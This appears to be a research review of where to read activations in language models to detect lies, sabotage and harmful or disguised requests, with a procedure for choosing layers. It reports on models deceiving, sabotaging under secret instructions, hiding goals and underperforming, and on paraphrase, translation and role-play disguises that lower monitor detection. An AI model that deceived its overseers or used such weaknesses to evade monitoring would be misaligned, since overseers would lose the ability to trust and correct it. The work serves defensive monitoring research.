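Nobody appears to have tested whether deception probes are most robust to rewording at middle layers. On unaltered text, detection often peaks between the middle of the model and about two-thirds of the way through. At late layers, a probe can pick up the answer the model is about to give instead of the one it represents as true. But the best layer for detecting a new kind of lie depends on the lie, and the training prompts seem to matter much more than the choice between middle and late layers.

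### The same sentence can be honest or a lie

A reply is deceptive only if it conflicts with what the model that wrote it represents as true, whereas a request for a bomb recipe is harmful whichever model receives it. In *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), two models with different hidden goals both denied having a certain goal, though only one of them was lying. The transcripts had the same structure, so a classifier with only the text could not have separated the lies from the honest denials, but a probe did so with an AUROC of 0.995.

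A harm monitor can work from the user's prompt, but a deception monitor usually has to read the model's reply, or a follow-up question placed after it. Depth may also matter for a different reason, since an early layer may come before the model has computed what is true, and a late layer prepares the reply, which contradicts the truth when the model lies.

### Late layers can point the wrong way

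*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) tested this with a game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

Jayabahu trained probes to read the bit using only conversations with allies. In those conversations the true bit and the correct answer are always the same, so the training data can't determine which of the two the probe learns. With rivals they are always opposite, so the same scores give:

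AUROC for the correct answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to lie to every rival, the probe's AUROC for the truth began to fall partway through the model and reached 0.006 at the last layer, where it ranked the truth almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 from layer 4 of 42 (10%) to the end. The truth was therefore still readable in the late layers, but the first probe had learned the wrong direction for them.

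This is the best evidence for avoiding late layers when looking for lies, but not every middle layer is safe. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe trained on allies had already fallen to 0.000 at layers 18 to 21 of 32 (56–66%), which are in the middle third.

The success at early layers also depended on the prompt stating the bit, since a probe could read a copy of it. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. Even a probe trained on both kinds of conversation was at chance through layer 16 of Gemma (38% depth), then rose to 1.000 by layer 24 (57% depth). There may be a useful range of layers after the model has worked out the truth and before the answer it is about to give dominates the activations, but the position of this range differs between models and tasks.

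### Layer sweeps and what they detect

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters argue for right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. They then trained a probe at each layer on the last token's activations. Accuracy was near 50% in early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the model and declined slightly after that. The best probes were over 90% accurate, but those on the 1.5B models were close to chance.

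*Rift* (2026) reports a very different result for Qwen2.5-1.5B. A probe trained on lies about geography detected lies about science with an AUROC of at least 0.965 at every layer. The AUROC was perfect at intermediate depths and lowest at the last layer. The difference in models alone seems unlikely to explain why deception was almost undetectable in one experiment and easy to detect at every layer in the other.

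The more likely reason is that *Rift* used a common template for eliciting lies, and it acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. In that case, the test shows transfer to a new topic but not to a new way of asking for a lie. High scores in the first few layers are a warning sign that the probe learned the template, as they were for the harm probes that learned the style of a prompt collection.

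Boxo and colleagues' early-layer results showed no such warning sign, so the peak in their layer sweep is somewhat better evidence about deception. But the models argued for wrong answers because they were prompted to, and the sweep didn't cover other kinds of lie.

### The best depth depends on the lie

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, did test other kinds. They trained probes mainly on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then applied them to four sets of lies from the Liars' Bench benchmark. The table gives the AUROC of their logistic probe at two depths of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B.

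| Lie | 20% depth | 66% depth |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The deeper layer was better on the first two sets and worse on the third. The two depths' averages over all four sets were nearly tied, at 0.485 and 0.460.

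Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the deeper layer may lose surface cues that help with lies about hazardous topics. The third row doesn't fit that explanation very well, because the deeper layer still separated the lies from the honest answers, but in the opposite direction. Reversing its score of 0.31 gives 0.69, which is better than the early layer's 0.64. In the last row, the scores at both depths were strongly reversed. A builder couldn't correct these reversals without some labelled examples of the new kind of lie.

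Moustafa and colleagues found that information about deception was available at both 20% and 66% depth. When they asked the model whether its last response was deceptive and trained a new probe on each dataset, AUROC was at least 0.94 on three of the four datasets and 0.75–0.82 on the fourth, which contained wrong answers to hazardous questions. The comparison between depths also depended on the type of lie used for training. For detecting false claims about the model itself, exaggerations were the best training data at 20% depth and fabrications were the best at 66%.

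### Detecting the instruction to lie

Many deception probes follow a method from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues' *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). It pairs the same simple fact with two prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell which prompt came before the fact. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance, even though these situations were very different from the training data.

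However, the training label records what the prompt asked for, not whether the model lied. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the two agree. If the model lies at rate d_honest under the honest prompt and d_deceptive under the deceptive one, and both prompts are equally common:

agreement = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

For example, if a model lies 5% of the time under the honest instruction and 80% under the deceptive one, its behavior matches the instruction 87.5% of the time. A probe could reach that accuracy at detecting lies by detecting only which instruction the model was given. In one of Jayabahu's control experiments, probes could still tell the two instructions apart when the reply stated no value for the bit, so there was no lie to detect.

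Natarajan and colleagues found that the wording of these prompts mattered far more than the layer. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different prompt pairs, facts, token selections and layers. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC and the layer 2.7%. In Llama-3.3-70B the shares were 71.0% and 5.8%.

If the AUROCs had a standard deviation of 0.10, differences between prompts alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.084, and differences between layers alone about 0.016. But the Gemma layers were all between 50% and 76% depth. The result suggests that the choice of layer within this range matters little, but it doesn't cover early layers or the last one.

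The standard probe also did badly on some lies, with an AUROC of 0.374 on a set in which models contradicted known facts under pressure. A prompt pair about lying under pressure raised this to 0.697 at the same layer. Probes trained directly on each test set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so the layer contained nearly all the information needed for detection.

### Role-play, fiction and traces of fine-tuning

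Natarajan and colleagues' standard probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged an honest answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, possibly because a loyal spokesperson would be expected to lie. A probe like this may partly detect that the model is playing a role.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) chose deceptive role-play to train a probe at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, about halfway through the model. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 on one insider-trading test, 0.706 on another and 0.606 on a test of deliberate underperformance.

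They then broke the activations into 100 main directions of variation and asked a language model which ones seemed to describe deception in general. A probe restricted to 19 of these directions scored 0.881 on the second insider-trading test, but only 0.662 on underperformance. The original probe gave the most weight to directions that seemed specific to the role-play data, even though it read from a middle layer.

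Models may represent some lies along different directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that models have both general truthfulness directions and domain-specific ones. It also found that training a model to be an assistant further separated sycophantic lying from other kinds.

Fine-tuning creates another shortcut for probes. Researchers often train one model to answer honestly and another to answer falsely, then probe for the difference. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* includes a control in which two models were trained on random data, with no difference in honesty. A probe could still tell them apart with an AUROC of about 0.99 from layer 1 onwards. A probe trained on an honest and a dishonest model may therefore detect which model produced the activations rather than whether the model is lying.

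The same study added random noise to the dishonest activations and grouped the results by depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, average AUROC was 0.610 in early layers, 0.998 in middle layers and 1.000 in late layers. This is a poor test of robustness to rewording, because the gap between honest and dishonest activations at Llama's first layer was so small that noise of a fixed size easily hid it. Unlike the random noise, rewording also doesn't change activations equally in every direction.

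### Sabotage and hidden goals in *Telling FIBS*

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to reduce these shortcuts with much more varied training data. They define a knowing falsehood as a statement the model believes is false. In their training data, the conversation almost always contains the evidence against the statement, such as a tool result that contradicts the reply.

The 163,016 training conversations come from 28 sources. In many, an honest or deceptive answer is followed by a question, such as whether the answer was accurate, and then an honest or deceptive reply. The dataset includes all four combinations, so the probe can't rely on whether the first answer was a lie. This resembles Jayabahu's remedy of training on both allies and rivals.

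The probes use activations at 30%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 80% and 90% depth. There are four types:

- LinearEnsemble averages the scores of separate linear probes.
- MLPEnsemble does the same with small neural networks.
- EFC joins the layers and uses the average activation and how activations vary together across tokens.
- Axial is a small transformer that attends across both tokens and layers.

To test for sabotage, the researchers had AI agents do ordinary computer tasks, sometimes with secret instructions to do something else as well. After each step, they asked whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested and filled in the answer themselves:

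contrast = score after "No" − score after "Yes"

Suppose a lie normally scores 2 and an honest answer −2, but role-play adds 3 to both. After a harmless step, "No" is honest and scores 1, which would cause a false alarm at a threshold of 0. "Yes" is false and scores 5, so the contrast (the score for "No" minus the score for "Yes") is −4, the same as without the role-play.

The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of agent tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. The best text monitors that saw only the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. At a 1% false-positive rate on Qwen3.5-397B, the EFC probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more sabotage steps than a monitor using the language model Kimi K3. The researchers set the thresholds on the test data, so the rates in real use might differ.

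The probes may also have had an advantage because the agent's activations could reflect the secret instructions in its system prompt, which the text monitors couldn't see. The test partly controls for this by counting steps before the sabotage begins as harmless, so a probe that flags the instructions alone would raise false alarms.

The hidden-goal tests are harder for a probe because nothing in the conversation reveals whether a denial is true. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight fine-tuned models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the last. The probes were trained on general falsehoods, so traces of fine-tuning are a less likely explanation for these scores. But the model's own preference for admitting or denying a lie did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the axial probe.

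None of these scores is reported separately for the six depths. The closest per-layer evidence is a check that would have dropped any layer from the LinearEnsemble and MLPEnsemble probes if its training loss was 0.6 or more. The highest loss at any layer was 0.51, compared with about 0.69 for constant guessing, so the probes learned something at every depth from 30% to 90%. The check doesn't show which depth transferred best.

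*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still be a weak monitor. Its probe used layer 27 of GLM-4.7-Flash to detect falsified work by agents and had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-positive rate and 18.9% at 1%. The agents were Gemini models whose transcripts the researchers replayed through GLM, so the probe could detect signs of deception in the transcript but not what Gemini represented as true.

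### How researchers chose their layers

| Study | Depth | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Boxo and colleagues | Every layer | None needed; the peak comes from the reported scores |
| *Rift* | Every layer | None needed; the peak comes from the transfer scores |
| Moustafa and colleagues | 20% and 66% | Set in advance from earlier studies |
| Natarajan and colleagues | 50%, after trying 62% and 76% | Separate samples from three of the ten test datasets |
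| Yoo and Skapars | About 50% | Best transfer score in an earlier study |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Six depths, 30–90% | Evenly spread, with a check on training loss |

Only Moustafa and colleagues chose depths before testing and reported a separate score for each, and neither depth scored higher overall. The peaks in the two full sweeps may be partly due to chance.

### The closest tests of rewording

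The clearest comparison of layers under a change of wording tested probes for true and false statements, not for lies. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple facts and tested them on negated versions. The probes were nearly perfect on the simple facts from layer 4 onward. On the negated versions, AUROC was close to 0 at layers 4 to 10, meaning the probes ranked true statements below false ones. Probes in middle layers worked on both. This supports avoiding early layers, but it isn't a direct test of robustness to paraphrase, because negation changes a statement's meaning.

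*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on true and false statements altered in ways that mostly keep the meaning, including typos, unusual word order and translation into French and Spanish. True and false statements became harder to separate as the text became less like ordinary training data. The researchers trained new probes on the altered statements, so some of the loss must come from information becoming harder to read, not just from a wrongly chosen direction. They report only the best layer for each model and type of probe, so another layer might have lost less.

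Other studies reword the monitor's question instead of the lie. *Did you lie?* (2026) trained separate single-layer probes on questions asking whether the model had lied, been honest or been truthful. Their median balanced accuracies were 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79, respectively. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the probes fixed and changed the question. On SHADE-Arena, AUROC varied by up to 0.33 in Qwen3.5-2B but by no more than 0.06 in Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters. On BashArena, a more specific question improved most probes, and the main results use that question.

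The paraphrase study described earlier, which reworded the questions asked of fine-tuned models, didn't compare layers. The middle-layer hypothesis is harder to test directly for lies than for harmful requests. If researchers paraphrase a model's lie and paste it back into the conversation, the model didn't write those words, and its activations may differ for that reason. If they reword the prompt and let the model answer again, it may tell a different lie or none at all, so they would have to recheck every label.

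## Should a monitor read one layer or several, and how should layers be chosen?

A monitor should usually read several layers. The advantage over one well-chosen layer is small in AUROC, but larger at strict thresholds and on prompts from new sources. Reading several layers also avoids relying on a single depth, when the best depth varies so much between models and tests. But nobody seems to have compared single-layer and multi-layer monitors on paraphrased or translated versions of the same requests, so the case for using several layers to catch disguised requests is partly inference.

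### Three ways to combine layers

The simplest way to combine layers is to train a separate probe at each one and average their scores, as one of the deception monitors described earlier does at six depths. A variant called stacking trains a second small classifier to weight each layer's score.

Another method joins the activations end to end and trains one probe on the result:

score = w(1)·h(1) + w(2)·h(2) + … + w(L)·h(L) + b

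This is still a sum of one score per layer, but training fits all the weights together, so one layer's score can correct another's. Suppose a late layer's score is harm + style and an early layer's score is style alone. Subtracting the early score from the late one leaves only harm, whereas averaging them would count style twice. Training favors this subtraction only if the data includes harmless prompts in the same style as the harmful ones.

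Joining layers adds little computation at run time. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a joined probe needs about 377,000 operations per token in a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

A monitor can also model how the score or activation changes from layer to layer. The HERALD detector did this with a few summary numbers, such as how steadily the harm signal rose. Other detectors pass the whole sequence of layers to a small neural network.

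### When averaging helps

Averaging helps when layers fail on different requests. In this invented example, three probes score three disguised harmful requests, and the alarm threshold is 1.

| Case | Request | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers fail separately | Paraphrase | −1 | 3 | 3 | 1.7 |
| | Translation | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.7 |
| | Role-play | 3 | 3 | −1 | 1.7 |
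| Layers fail together | Paraphrase | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | Translation | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | Role-play | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In both cases, each layer catches two of the three requests. The average catches all three when the layers miss different requests, but only two when they miss the same one.

More generally, suppose each layer's score has a random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two layers have correlation ρ. The average of n layers then has an error variance of:

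σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Averaging scores from six layers reduces the standard deviation of the error by 59% if the layers' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but by only 4% if ρ is 0.9. Neighbouring layers probably have highly correlated errors, because each layer's activation is the previous layer's plus what that layer adds. Six layers spread through the model should therefore help more than six adjacent ones. Averaging cannot correct for paraphrase or obfuscation that lowers the score at every depth.

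*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tests two other rules for combining a shallow and a deep probe. One raises an alarm only when both probes fire, and the other when at least one does. If each probe caught 90% of harmful requests and falsely flagged 1% of harmless ones, with independent errors, requiring both to fire would catch 81% and falsely flag 0.01%. Requiring only one would catch 99% and falsely flag about 2%.

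### One layer against many on new benchmarks

The broadest comparison comes from Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, who tested nine chat-tuned models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters on seven safety benchmarks. All the main methods read the last token of the prompt:

- The single-layer probe used whichever layer did best on validation prompts taken from the training data.
- Stacked boundary scores combined a separate linear probe's score from every layer.
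- Stacked class-average scores did the same with mean-difference probes.
- The movement model was a small neural network that processed the change in activation from each layer to the next.
- Geometry-Lite measured each activation's margin, or how far it lay on the harmful or harmless side of a boundary. It used three kinds of boundary at every layer and summarised the results in 39 numbers.

The table gives averages over the nine models. For the last column, the researchers trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh, leaving out each in turn.

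| Method | AUROC, familiar benchmarks | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 3% FPR | AUROC, left-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 34.1% | 56.4% | 0.842 |
| Stacked class-average scores | 0.911 | 28.0% | 46.6% | 0.889 |
| Movement model | 0.945 | 35.8% | 56.7% | 0.897 |
| Stacked boundary scores | 0.954 | 38.5% | 64.1% | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 40.9% | 64.3% | 0.898 |

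On familiar benchmarks, stacking boundary scores from several layers raised AUROC by only 0.013 over the single layer, but it caught 7.7 percentage points more of the harmful prompts at a 3% false-positive rate. On held-out benchmarks, every multi-layer method beat the single layer by about 0.05 AUROC. Using several layers wasn't enough by itself, since stacking class-average scores did worse than the single layer on familiar benchmarks.

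The closest test of an unseen disguise used the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak, which the researchers left out of training. The single-layer probe's AUROC averaged 0.835, compared with 0.965 for stacked boundary scores and 0.990 for Geometry-Lite. The single-layer average was pulled down by a score of 0.600 on Qwen3-1.7B, where the stacked scores reached 0.905. Combining layers may therefore be useful mainly because it reduces the risk of relying on a layer that transfers badly.

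It didn't help on BeaverTails, where all five methods had an AUROC between 0.733 and 0.767, so the choice of depth was probably not the problem there.

### Position matters more than movement

Sim and Park also grouped Geometry-Lite's 39 numbers by the kind of information they carry and tested each group separately. On familiar benchmarks, the numbers describing the margins' position, such as the final margin and the share of layers on the harmful side, gave an AUROC of 0.954. Those describing movement towards the harmful side gave 0.900, and those describing the shape of the path across layers gave 0.851. Adding the movement numbers to the position numbers changed AUROC by no more than 0.002 in any test.

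The result suggests that a monitor gains little from tracking movement if it already has the score at each layer, although the position group does include one measure of movement, the net change in margin between the first and last layers. The movement model's strong result on left-out benchmarks is consistent with this. The changes between layers add up to the last activation minus the first, so a neural network trained on movement can largely recover position.

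The type of boundary mattered more under benchmark shift. The next table compares versions of Geometry-Lite that used one boundary type or all three. Its last two columns cover three harder benchmarks, each left out of training in turn.

| Boundary | AUROC, familiar benchmarks | AUROC, harder left-out benchmarks | TPR at 5% FPR, same benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to class averages | 0.883 | 0.837 | 37.5% |
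| Nearest neighbours | 0.942 | 0.789 | 20.2% |
| Trained linear boundary | 0.950 | 0.825 | 33.8% |
| All three | 0.955 | 0.821 | 29.1% |

The full version did best on familiar data, but it caught fewer harmful prompts on the harder held-out benchmarks than class averages alone. Class averages can't fit quirks of the training prompts as closely as a trained boundary can, which limits their accuracy on familiar data but may make them more reliable on new data. Choosing a combination by its results on familiar benchmarks would therefore have favored the version that missed more harmful prompts on the held-out ones.

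### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind chose

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic joined the activations from every layer, while Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used only the layer halfway through the model.

Anthropic's researchers compared probes that read different numbers of layers in Claude Sonnet 4. They tested them on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers (people paid to find jailbreaks) whose work they had kept out of the training data. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the all-layer probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers always did worse. This supports using many layers, but it doesn't show which depths mattered, or whether the benefit came from reading at more depths or from having more weights to train.

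Those attacks were fixed in advance. In a live test, red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking a system that passed suspicious exchanges from the probe to a second classifier and combined the two scores. They found one attack that drew detailed answers to most of the eight target questions. This is good evidence that the whole system is robust, but the result can't be credited to the all-layer probe alone.

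The second classifier probably helped because it made different mistakes. On the earlier set of jailbreaks, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier worked best. If all of a model's layers fail on the same disguise, a separate classifier may be a better addition than another layer.

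Google DeepMind's researchers list the lack of an all-layer comparison as a limitation. They used one layer partly because they saved activations to disk to try many probe designs quickly, and the storage needed grows with the number of layers. Anthropic's team recomputed activations during training instead of saving them.

Under distribution shift, the Gemini probe missed few known jailbreaks, but it missed 26.3% of attacks spread over several turns and 42.5% of requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7% of the stories. The halfway layer may not explain these misses, because other probes at the same layer missed fewer attacks, in some cases by raising many more false alarms. These figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 1.4%, because the models, topics, attacks and thresholds all differed.

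### Attention and MLP outputs

Most probes read the residual stream, but a monitor can also read what a layer's attention or MLP block adds to it. In a forum post, Cappelli reported that MLP outputs separated harmful from harmless prompts two to six times better than the residual stream did.

That post is weak evidence. It measured separation as 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the average activation for eight harmful prompts and the average for eight harmless ones. This measure can change greatly even when the prompts remain equally easy to classify. Suppose the two averages are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives a separation of 1. Adding (10, 10) to every activation moves the averages to (11, 10) and (10, 11) and reduces the separation to 0.0045. The distances between prompts don't change, and a linear probe can classify them as before with a new threshold. Residual stream activations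 may contain a large shared component like this. The code published with the post also reads only the residual stream, so it can't reproduce the comparison.

Better evidence comes from *Segment-Level Coherence*, which joined all layers and compared the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. It used the version of AUROC described earlier that emphasises low false-positive rates. For conversations about biological weapons, attention outputs beat the residual stream by 1.5 points in Llama and 2.4 in Gemma, while MLP outputs beat it by 3.6 points in Qwen. For chemical weapons, MLP outputs scored highest in all three models, by 12, 6.6 and 10.9 points.

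These gaps are surprising because a probe that reads the residual stream at every layer can subtract one layer's activation from the next to recover the sum of that layer's attention and MLP outputs. Its disadvantage must come from being unable to separate the two outputs, or from training that doesn't find the right subtraction. The choice of source might matter more for a single-layer probe, which can't subtract anything. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* compared single-layer probes on Llama-3.1-8B and found that those reading attention outputs had higher average accuracy than those reading the residual stream, by 1 point on familiar data and 5 points on a different distribution.

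MLP outputs aren't the best source for probes in general. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026), probes on attention outputs detected harm better on average than probes on MLP outputs in all 36 models tested, with the largest gap in early layers. Adding an MLP's output to the residual stream left harm about as easy to detect as before, or made it slightly harder to detect.

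Weng and colleagues also found that late MLPs contribute most to refusal in chat-tuned models. A probe on late MLP outputs might partly detect whether the model is about to refuse, and many jailbreaks suppress that signal. None of these studies compared the three sources on disguised versions of the same requests. Attention and MLP outputs are worth testing alongside the residual stream, but the evidence doesn't support switching to either by default.

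### A procedure for choosing layers

No published study follows all the steps below, but each one addresses a problem in the experiments described so far.

1. **Fix the readout.** Choose the token positions and the type of probe before comparing layers, or repeat the whole comparison for each readout. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* found that two ways of reading tokens gave nearly perpendicular harm directions at the same layer, so a layer that suits one may not suit the other.
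2. **Split the data by request and source.** Keep every version of a request in the same split, so that a probe can't succeed by remembering it. Reserve some sources and some kinds of disguise for the final test.
3. **Sweep all depths.** Train a probe at every layer, along with a few combinations of widely spaced layers. Include hard negatives in both training and validation.
4. **Disguise the validation data.** Paraphrase, misspell, translate and reframe the harmful prompts, then do the same to the harmless ones. If only harmful prompts appear inside jailbreak templates, a layer that detects templates will look excellent.
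5. **Compare layers at a realistic threshold.** Set each probe's threshold using ordinary harmless traffic, then measure how many harmful prompts it catches under each disguise and how many hard negatives it flags. This takes a lot of harmless data. With 1,000 prompts, a 0.1% false-positive rate allows just one false alarm.
6. **Freeze everything.** Fix the layer or combination, the probe's weights and the threshold.
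7. **Test once on unseen disguises.** Report detection and false alarms separately for each disguise. Then let attackers who know about the monitor try to evade it.

The average over disguises can be a poor basis for step 5 because an attacker can choose the disguise. Suppose one layer catches 95% of paraphrases, 95% of misspelled requests and 20% of translations, while another catches 70%, 70% and 65%. The first has the higher average, 70% against 68%, but an attacker who tries translation will get past it 80% of the time. The second layer is safer unless translated attacks are rare.

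Clean validation data can also favour layers that transfer badly. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, the best layer for one Llama probe was layer 1, although the paper reports that probes at layer 2 and below generalised poorly. A probe at layer 11 had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same kind of data, so the risk was avoidable. When several layers are nearly tied, it makes sense to choose the one whose performance varies least across disguises, or to average a few of them.

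### Why the best test score is too high

Choosing a layer by its test score makes the monitor look better than it is, because the winning layer is partly the luckiest one. Suppose all 32 layers of a model would catch 80% of harmful prompts in the long run, and a researcher tests each on 200 prompts. Each measured rate has a standard error of:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 2.8 percentage points

If the layers' errors were independent, the best of the 32 would be expected to score about 86%, roughly two standard errors too high, and then score 80% on new prompts. Layers tend to fail on many of the same prompts, so the inflation would be smaller. But many of the differences between layers in this field are only a few points, which luck could easily produce.

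Kramár and colleagues provide a real example, though they varied only the probes' random starting weights, not the layer. They trained each of ten probe designs 100 times and chose one version of each by its validation loss. The chosen probes had an average test loss of 0.041. Choosing the versions with the best test results instead would have lowered the reported average by about a third, to 0.028.

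Luck explains only part of that gap. The test data included jailbreaks, long prompts and multi-turn conversations, which the validation data lacked, so some versions may have been better at handling them. The researchers suggest that a better mix of validation data might have led them to choose those versions, which is the reason for putting disguised prompts in the validation set. Choosing versions on the test set would also find some of the better ones, but would leave no untouched data to measure how good they were.

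Choosing settings on the test set tends to inflate the score more when a researcher tries more options. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tuned the balance between their probe and a text classifier this way, but this was a single number and equal weights did almost as well, so it probably made little difference. A sweep over 32 layers, three sources of activations and five readouts has 480 options, and the best test score among them could be well above what the monitor would achieve in use.
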